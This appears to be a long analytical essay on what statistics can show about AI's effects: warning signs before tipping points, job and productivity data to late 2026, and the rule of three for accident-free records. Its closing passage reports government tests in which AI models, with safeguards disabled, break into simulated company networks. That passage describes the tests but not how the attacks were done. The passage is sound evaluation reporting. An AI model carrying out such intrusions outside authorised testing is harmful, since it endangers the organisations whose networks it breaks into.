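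The researchers' own test was on honeybee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two of a mite infestation. In mathematical models of a colony, the population shrinks as more foragers die, until at a critical death rate the colony cannot survive. Recovery slows in these models before the collapse. In simulations, every indicator gave a statistically significant signal with 10,000 days (27 years) of data, far more than beekeepers have. The expected trends also appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, but still only modestly.

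Other systems show different warning signs or none. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe shifts that follow a drop in variance and autocorrelation rather than the usual rise. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. According to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), when one system drives another, a warning may be possible for the first but not the second.

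*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports laboratory experiments on a heated device that breaks into loud, regular sound waves when the power passes a certain point. Early warning signs produced no false warnings in a run where the power stayed below that point, but they gave less warning the faster the experimenters raised the power. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such signs with AI, which is improving quickly.

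False alarms are common outside the laboratory, and researchers can miss them because they usually test warning signs only on famous collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated stable populations and selected the ones that had collapsed by chance. A run of bad luck looks much like slow recovery, so these populations could show the same warning patterns as ones approaching a tipping point. A warning sign can therefore seem to work when tested on past collapses, even if it would not have helped anyone predict them.

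False alarms are a bigger problem when collapses are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 industries are close to a collapse in employment, and a warning sign appears in 70 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. The sign will then appear in about 32 industries, only three or four of which are close to a collapse.

Slowing recovery may also be the wrong warning sign for jobs. If a few clerks at the insurance office fell ill in year 8, the office would replace them as quickly as in year 1, because a clerk still cost less than the machine. The warning signs that worked, such as the machine's speed or the price of horses, came from how each business worked and not from a general law of tipping points.

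### Breaks in the records of AI-exposed jobs

Researchers have already used break tests in the debate about AI and employment. Many people date AI's effect on jobs from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) checked that date against American unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, with which the lead author is affiliated, helped fund the work.

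They calculated a monthly "unemployment risk" for each of 22 broad groups of occupations in each state:

risk = 4u / (4u + e)

Here u is the number of people from that group claiming benefits in one week of the month, and e is the number employed. Multiplying u by four roughly converts the weekly count into a monthly one. With 10,000 claimants and 960,000 people employed, the risk is 40,000 in a million, or 4 percent. The measure leaves out people who cannot claim, including many new graduates.

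Frank and colleagues also scored each group's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time or less. The scores run from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs. The risk in exposed jobs started to climb in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, from an unusually low point after the pandemic. Comparing averages from before and after the release hides this early rise and can make ChatGPT seem responsible. Average risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose from 2.4 percent in 2022 to 4.6 percent in 2023–25, an increase of 87 percent, while in construction it rose by only 5 percent.

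The researchers sorted the groups into five levels of exposure and ran a Bai-Perron-style search for break dates on each level, so they did not have to choose a date themselves.

| Exposure to AI | Breaks from 2020 onwards |
|---|---|
| Lowest | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 |
| Second lowest | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022 |
| Middle | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022, June 2023 |
| Second highest | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022, April 2023 |
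| Highest | April 2020, April 2021, April 2022, April 2023 |

The pandemic caused the April 2020 break by raising claims everywhere. The 2023 break appears only in the three more exposed levels and comes five to seven months after ChatGPT's release. Risk levelled off or fell after the 2023 break, so its timing alone would be misleading as evidence that AI had begun to destroy jobs.

The exact dates of the breaks are not very reliable. The researchers required at least 12 months between breaks, and most of the breaks from 2020 onwards are exactly 12 months apart, which suggests that the rule partly determined their dates. The rule also meant that the search could have found a break at ChatGPT's release in November 2022 only if the April 2022 break had moved or disappeared.

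Even a precise date for the change would not identify its cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ. All three affected the kinds of office work that score high on AI exposure. Exposed jobs appeared to deteriorate sharply after ChatGPT's release in a regression that left out the link between exposure and interest rates. That effect vanished when Frank and colleagues included the link.

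This does not prove that interest rates were responsible. Before ChatGPT's release, the Federal Reserve's rate had been above 3 percent in only two months of the period, so the months after the release are nearly the same as the months with high rates. The researchers stress that the two explanations can barely be separated with these data.

A break's date is more useful for ruling causes out. ChatGPT cannot have started a rise that began months before it existed, and the only earlier AI tool that seems relevant, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, could hardly have affected legal or clerical jobs by then. The dates do not rule out a later effect. If the hiring slump eased in 2023 while AI began to replace some workers, the two effects could have cancelled out and left the risk flat. Separating them would require records of which employers adopted AI and what then happened to their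 staff.

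## What job and productivity figures to late 2026 can and cannot show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job stayed at 80.7 percent.

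Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains how jobs and unemployment could fall together. The labour force is growing slowly, so a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment steady, and survey noise will sometimes make such a small gain look like a loss. Over the six months to November, employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month and unemployment fell by 0.27 percentage points.

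Layoffs are also rare. Lichtenberg reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls. In early November, the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000, the lowest on record.

### What a stable total can tell apart

These totals are strong evidence against the claim that mass job loss from AI has begun. Suppose the claim means that AI is already reducing total employment by 2 percent a year. The chance of seeing figures as steady as those of 2026 might then be 5 percent, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio would be 10 against the claim. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a ratio well above 1.

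The same totals provide almost no evidence about whether mass job loss will follow once AI can do whole jobs cheaply, because people who expect that but think AI cannot yet do so also expected little disruption in 2026.

Totals can also hide many job losses from AI. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September. If AI eliminated 100,000 jobs a month, that would be less than 2 percent of monthly hires, and slightly stronger job growth elsewhere in the economy could offset it. Researchers therefore look for changes in particular occupations, industries and age groups.

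### Changes in the mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations, reasoning that the mix would change faster than it used to if AI were replacing some kinds of worker. A standard measure is half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share, ignoring plus and minus signs. If clerks fall from 20 to 17 percent of all workers, nurses rise from 10 to 12 and builders from 5 to 6, the measure is half of 3 + 2 + 1, or 3 percent. This is the smallest share of workers who would have had to change occupation to produce the new mix.

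The researchers wrote for Brookings in 2025 that the mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix had not clearly tracked AI's arrival.

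Meng and Chen's re-estimate showed that this comparison could not exclude even the case in which all the time people save with AI turns into lower employment. The comparison would also miss an employment loss spread evenly across occupations, because each occupation's share would stay the same. Such a loss would show up in the totals, so the two measures are more informative together.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares 72 industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment. They had lost jobs at least as fast in the three years before, and new workplaces more than replaced the losses. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average lost an extra 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. With that much uncertainty, the comparison would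 detect a real difference four times out of five only if it were about 5 points or more.

They also work out what a lack of change can rule out. In their model, a business that suddenly needs fewer hours for the same output cannot immediately find customers for more output. If AI became 50 percent more efficient overnight, paid hours across the economy would fall by 4.6 percent within a year. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, roughly the pace of adoption so far, hours would fall by only about 0.25 percent and recover by the seventh year.

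The payroll figures contradict the sudden version. They fit the gradual one, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the figures fit no effect equally well. The data exclude a sudden shock of that size having already happened, but they do not make a future one any less likely.

The tightest published limit on AI's effect on earnings and hours comes from a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Esposito and Zhang cite. Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish administrative records and found no effect two years after adoption. They could rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

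### Young workers

The best-known evidence of harm concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for events that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was greatest where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home.

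The 16 percent decline in exposed jobs is relative to other jobs, so it does not show how many jobs disappeared. Exposed jobs could have fallen by 12 percent while others grew by 5 percent, or stayed level while others grew by 19 percent.

The gap has not closed since. Revelio Labs, which tracks employment through online professional profiles, repeated the comparison and found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers by August 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang. The gap was 7 percent for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations.

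Rising interest rates may also explain part of this, as in the study of break dates by Frank and colleagues. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's January 2026 collection of reports from businesses, which described AI's effect on employment as limited so far, with larger effects expected in the coming years. But one IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

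Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study how people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education fared in the job market in summer 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

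Graduate unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations where people can work remotely. They present their results as a description rather than as an estimate of what AI caused.

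Suppose the survey reaches 2,000 of these graduates each summer and 7 percent are normally unemployed. The standard error is then 0.57 percentage points for one summer and 0.64 for the difference between one summer and the average of four others. Unemployment among them would have to rise by about 1.6 points, to 8.6 percent, for such a comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Ordinary year-to-year variation would make the required increase larger.

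*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Both findings could be right. If the most exposed majors account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which the comparison of summers would probably miss. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed, too. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a general collapse in graduate hiring, but much weaker evidence about graduates in a few exposed subjects.

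### Who is taking longer to find work

Kaymak finds that people in exposed occupations are taking longer to find work, which raises the question of how much of the general slowdown AI explains. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) partly answers it. The paper divides workers by how securely attached they are to employment. About 55 percent of the population almost always has a job, and another 14 percent is strongly attached but unemployed more often than the first group.

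When people in the first group lose a job, they usually find another quickly. Between November 2022 and September 2025, their chance of finding a new job fell by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the second group. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 points for the first group and 10 for the second. The recent gap between the groups is therefore unusual, and it is widest for people in exposed occupations such as programming, financial analysis and engineering.

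*Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) calculates how much each group contributed to the fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The rate fell most steeply for securely attached workers in exposed occupations, but they make up a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most about a third of the overall fall. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. AI can't easily explain why people in those occupations, such as builders and carers, are also taking longer to find work.

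Their results only partly match those of the payroll study. They found only a modest decline in job-finding among new entrants to the labour force, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the harm was concentrated among young workers. Part of the difference may come from what each study measures. A graduate who settles for a job in an unexposed occupation counts as having found work, but exposed occupations still employ one fewer young person.

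The median time unemployed people have spent looking for work can rise even when nobody is worse off. In November it reached 12.2 weeks, a five-year high, which some people took as a sign of decline. Berger points out that the number of long-term unemployed had hardly changed, while the number of people out of work for 14 weeks or less had fallen. If 60 of 100 unemployed people recently lost their jobs and 15 of them find work, the long-term share rises from 40 to 47 percent. *Are Americans still looking?* (Minneapolis Fed, 2026) similarly finds that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, although long-term job seekers make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most groups.

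### The missing hires

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that estimated how many people employers have not hired. The report came from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. By its estimate, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

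The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million gap assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. The gap disappears if, even without AI, white-collar job growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower each year after 2019. Slower growth in the labour force could explain some of that slowdown, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

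Critics of the flat-trend argument should be careful with this estimate, because it relies on the method they object to. It assumes that growth would have continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate, and attributes any difference between that rate and actual growth to later events.

### Which figures could move first

Slower hiring can shrink a group of workers without any layoffs. In an invented occupation with 1,000 workers, 100 are under 25. Each year 100 workers leave and employers hire 100, 40 of them under 25. The under-25 group also loses 40 people a year, who quit or turn 25. If employers hire 30 young people instead of 40, and as many older people as before, the number of young workers falls by 10 percent in the first year, while total employment falls by only 1 percent. The number of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore a leading indicator of total employment in those jobs, as the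 number of foals was for the horse population.

The earliest sign of all would be the cost of getting a task done by AI. Esposito and Zhang assume that a business gives a task to AI when the full cost of an acceptable result is lower than the cost of a person:

cost of an acceptable AI result = cost per attempt × number of attempts + hourly wage × hours of checking and correction

Suppose a report takes an employee an hour at $40, and AI needs two attempts at $3 each. If someone at the same wage must then spend 55 minutes checking and correcting the result, the total is about $43, and the employer is better off without AI. Even free AI would save only about $3. If AI becomes reliable enough that checking takes 12 minutes, the total drops to $14. This change would not show up in AI prices alone, because the saving comes from less time spent checking.

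| Series | Why it could move early | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of an acceptable AI result | Employers switch when it falls below the cost of a person | There appears to be no official series |
| Vacancies | Employers can withdraw an advertisement at once | In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026 |
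| Hires | Employers can stop hiring before they dismiss anyone | Low, at 3.4 percent of payrolls in September 2026 |
| Entry-level pay | Pay can fall when more people compete for fewer openings | Little change within exposed jobs, but 13 percent lower earnings for graduates in the most exposed majors |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | New hires are a large share of this group | Down 16 to 20 percent relative to less exposed jobs |
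| Layoffs | Employers dismiss staff once slower hiring is not enough | Close to record lows |

The two findings on pay measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less. The Census Bureau's figure covers graduates' pay in whatever job they take, so it also falls when they take jobs in worse-paid sectors.

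Two articles from the Dallas Fed support the view that the vacancy figures reflect AI. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Tucker Smith (2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 were using AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), Smith concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Esposito and Zhang report that another study, of nearly all American job postings up to March 2025, found 13 percent fewer postings for routine roles after ChatGPT's release and 20 percent more for analytical, technical and creative ones. This looks more like a shift in the kinds of workers employers want than a fall in total demand for workers.

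An early fall in employment figures can also exaggerate the eventual loss of jobs. Payroll statistics quickly record a job lost at an existing company, but new work often begins in companies that don't yet have employees. As computers spread between 1978 and 1998, firms founded before 1978 lost a net 5.7 million jobs, while firms founded later grew to provide 42 percent of payroll employment. Two recent studies cited by Esposito and Zhang found that AI raised the number of new businesses by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where it is most useful for starting one. If these businesses hire as the firms founded after 1978 did, early figures will overstate the eventual job losses. But many of them are small, and a founder who can use AI for most of the work may never need to hire.

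### What employers expect

Executives can report effects too small to show up in national statistics. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks and a university asked the same questions in each country (NBER, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*).

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. For the next three years, executives on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

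If the executives' forecast came true for the whole United States, which has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, it would reduce employment by about 1.1 million jobs over three years, or 31,000 a month. With monthly job figures as noisy as November's, nobody could confidently detect a change that small in the total. The forecast also describes gradual change. The survey asked executives what they expected, not what they would do at a given level of AI ability, so it doesn't show how they would respond if AI could replace an entire department.

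*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey of executives, which similarly found little evidence of a near-term fall in total employment. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, and smaller ones expected modest gains. Routine clerical roles were already declining, while relative demand for skilled technical staff was rising.

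### Productivity

American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the average for the 2010s. Quarterly growth rates vary much more. Newsroom America lists annual rates of 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 percent for the third, so a single quarter's rate is weak evidence of a trend.

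A year of 2.1 percent growth is overwhelming evidence that explosive growth has not started, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether AI has begun to add a percentage point a year. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a 2.1 percent result is only 1.2 times as probable when the average is 2 percent as when AI has raised it to 3 percent. The same result is about a million times as probable with an average of 2 percent as with an average of 10 percent.

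The executives' forecast would be even harder to confirm. A gain of 1.4 percent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, and even a rise of half a point would take more than fifty years to detect reliably in annual productivity figures. Surveys of firms are much better suited to detecting an effect of that size.

### Calm as refutation and calm as delay

Most of the researchers draw narrower conclusions than people who cite figures like theirs. The Budget Lab's team wrote in 2025 that its finding of stability could change at any point. Borovičková and Macaluso call AI an important but not dominant cause of slower job-finding.

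In an essay that Lichtenberg describes, the political writer Richard Hanania treats steady economic figures as evidence against the alarming forecasts about AI. He notes that world growth averaged 3.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 2.9 percent from 2023 to 2025, and that interest rates look normal. He mainly disputes a May 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Hanania sees hardly any movement in that direction.

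This is fair criticism of the early end of the forecast. Unemployment was far below 10 percent after one year, and it has since fallen. But the forecast runs until May 2030, and by November 2026 only an eighth of the time between its earliest and latest dates had passed. The growth figures stop in 2025, so they mostly cover years in which people used AI for very little of their work.

Hanania's explanation for steady employment is that managers may keep staff whom AI could replace because they like having people to supervise, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, or would feel guilty about dismissing them. If so, employment would stay flat for a while whether or not AI could do the work, which makes flat employment weaker evidence about what AI can do.

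Goldman Sachs interprets the same lack of disruption as a delay in job losses, and its outlook for 2027 allows for one more year like this before AI displaces more workers. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, estimated in October that up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI.

The bank has a reason for this that does not depend on the calm. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Employers seem to put off replacing people until falling sales force them to cut costs. A recession could also make it harder for the managers Hanania describes to protect staff they don't need.

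This makes Goldman's forecast reasonable, although the calm of 2026 is not evidence for it. The forecast will also be hard to test soon, because the bank expects the economy to grow by 2.4 percent in 2027 without a recession, and another calm year would fit Hanania's view equally well. The forecast would be easier to test if Goldman said how far employment in exposed jobs should fall in the next recession compared with earlier ones.

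### How the forecasts for 2026 fared

Some people made testable predictions. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, worried that graduates in 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Fairlie and Wu quote both, along with Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z, who said that until December 2025 AI had not been good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting.

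Fink's fear did not come true for graduates as a whole. Huang's statement fits the national total better than it fits the most exposed jobs. If Andreessen is right, only the 2026 figures test the effect of capable AI on employment, and AI can't have caused most of the earlier fall in young people's employment.

| View | What it should have predicted for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss starts in 2026 | More layoffs, higher unemployment and fewer jobs for graduates in general | Layoffs stayed low, unemployment fell and graduate unemployment did not jump |
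| AI displaces people gradually, starting with the most exposed jobs | Stable totals, with less hiring and fewer young workers in exposed jobs | Both happened, though interest rates may explain part of the decline |
| AI does not reduce employment | Stable totals, and no lasting gap between exposed and other jobs except from other causes | Totals were stable, but the gap remained |
| Job loss comes abruptly once AI can do whole jobs | Stable totals until then | Totals were stable, as people with the two previous views also expected |

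The second view fits the evidence best so far, because it predicted both the steady totals and the weakness in entry-level jobs exposed to AI. It fits only slightly better than the third while the cause of that weakness is disputed. A stronger job market could help to distinguish the two views. If young people's employment in exposed jobs recovers along with hiring elsewhere, interest rates and the pandemic boom were probably the main cause. AI becomes the more likely explanation if hiring recovers but the gap keeps widening.

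## What a clean accident record proves

Researchers get new job and productivity figures every month or quarter, but the AI accidents people fear most have not happened, so the only figure for those is zero. How much that zero proves depends on how many chances the accidents have had to happen and how closely those chances resemble future ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose an accident has the same small probability, p, in each of n independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To set an upper limit on p, statisticians look for the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

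(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a surgeon who has performed 300 operations of a new kind without a death can rule out a death rate above 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The true rate could still be 0.5 percent, or zero. The rule slightly overstates the limit when there are few trials. For ten operations without a death, it gives 30 percent, but the exact limit is 26 percent.

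A clean accident record has to be very long to show that a risk is very low. To show from the record alone that a disaster happens no more than once in a thousand years on average, people would need 3,000 years without one.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

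That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If driverless cars actually had a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of proving it. The same formula gives 1.1 billion miles if they halved the death rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so proving a 20 percent reduction in injuries would take only 161 million miles.

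Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's figures imply about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Three of its five metropolitan areas had no such crashes at all. The limits in the table come from the rule of three.

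| Area | Miles driven | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean records in Los Angeles and Austin are good evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers there. Atlanta's record isn't enough by itself to show this, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

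Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these figures are not direct evidence on Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The figures cover surface streets in places with little snow. Waymo publishes the comparison itself, but bases it on crash reports that federal regulators require. Some serious crashes by human drivers probably go unreported to the police, which would make Waymo look worse by comparison.

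Kalra and Paddock argued that companies could not collect this much evidence before putting the cars on the road, and Waymo collected it mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo uses separate safety arguments and tests to decide whether its software is ready, then checks that decision against the crash record.

Even a billion miles of driving would provide little evidence about some dangers, such as the crashes caused by cyberattacks that Kalra and Paddock mention. One attack could affect thousands of cars that run the same software, so miles driven by different cars are not independent trials of that risk.

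### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Aviation has much stricter targets. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

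In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

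Fixing each bug as it is found and projecting the improvement forward can still take impractically long. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after one fix to less than 0.1 percent after six. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

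Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones left cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

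Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and several versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. With more reliable programs, researchers could test for a century without seeing a joint failure and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

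Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple formula for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing:

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If its record is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without an accident has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. This estimate is close to what we get from the version of Laplace's rule that gives the chance of a break in growth over several years. To conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a billion hours without an accident, we would need to have seen it do so for a billion hours already, or have strong reasons from elsewhere to trust it.

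### Chances that were not really chances

All these calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, because the two users give it different inputs. Test results indicate performance only if the tests resemble actual use, and a threshold is a point beyond which conditions differ from those in the record.

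The calculations also assume that the accident could have happened in the past trials. Suppose a dog has lived behind a fence for 1,000 days and has never bitten a passer-by. The rule of three limits the risk to 0.3 percent a day only if the dog could have reached a passer-by on all of those days. If the gate was open on only 30 of them, the limit is 3/30, or 10 percent, for each day the gate is open. If the gate was never open, the record sets no limit on that risk.

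Steven Pinker was right that, when he wrote, no AI program had tried to take over a laboratory, but no program of that time could have succeeded. The record from those years therefore doesn't show whether a program capable of a takeover would attempt one.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a three-hour teleconference about launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Some engineers worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints.

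Cherry's *Challenger* reprints part of a 1989 article by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley about the data the group discussed. A chart showed the temperature and the number of damaged O-rings for seven earlier flights. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so the group concluded that the record had no evidence of a temperature effect. Some participants wanted to wait until it was warmer than 53°F, because the flight at that temperature had the most damaged rings, but Thiokol recommended launching on schedule. Hot gas leaked through a joint, and the shuttle broke up.

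The chart left out the 16 flights without damage because people thought they were irrelevant to the effect of temperature. All 16 had taken place at 66°F or above. A chart of every flight would have shown damage on all four flights below 65°F and on three of the 19 warmer ones. The undamaged flights were valuable evidence once someone looked at the conditions they flew in.

Dalal and his co-authors estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with at least 2 percent at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends a curve 22 degrees beyond the data, but it was still a better guide than the absence of earlier disasters. By the rule of three, 23 launches without a loss could not rule out a loss rate of 12 percent, even in familiar weather.

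### The peace since 1945

There has been no war on the scale of the world wars since 1945, and many people take this as evidence that the risk has fallen for good. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this using the sizes and dates of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his models, the process that produces wars never changes, yet they often produced quiet periods like the present one. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

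In a simplified model where great wars come at random, once every 50 years on average, the chance of none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be about 20 percent. By the rule of three, that chance would fall to 5 percent only after 150 years.

The risk of great wars may still have fallen, despite Clauset's result. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten the wait before researchers could detect a change. People who credit nuclear weapons or trade with lowering the risk may be right, but they need evidence beyond the length of the peace.

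### From no successes to success every time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. An attack on one of its simulated company networks takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would need 20 hours of human work. The institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

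The institute reports results on a harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The network had strong protection and no planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it, but the two newer models named in the title did so in every run they completed, without human help.

The conditions favoured the models, though. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result does not mean members of the public could use these models to break into a well-defended company.

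The earlier model's failures were no guide to how its successors would perform. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 15 percent on its success rate, but that bound doesn't apply to the next model. An observer who treated all the models as one series would have seen a perfect safety record right up until a later model succeeded.

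Steady progress can produce this pattern when an attack needs many steps. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps right, with no retries, and has the same chance of success at each.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

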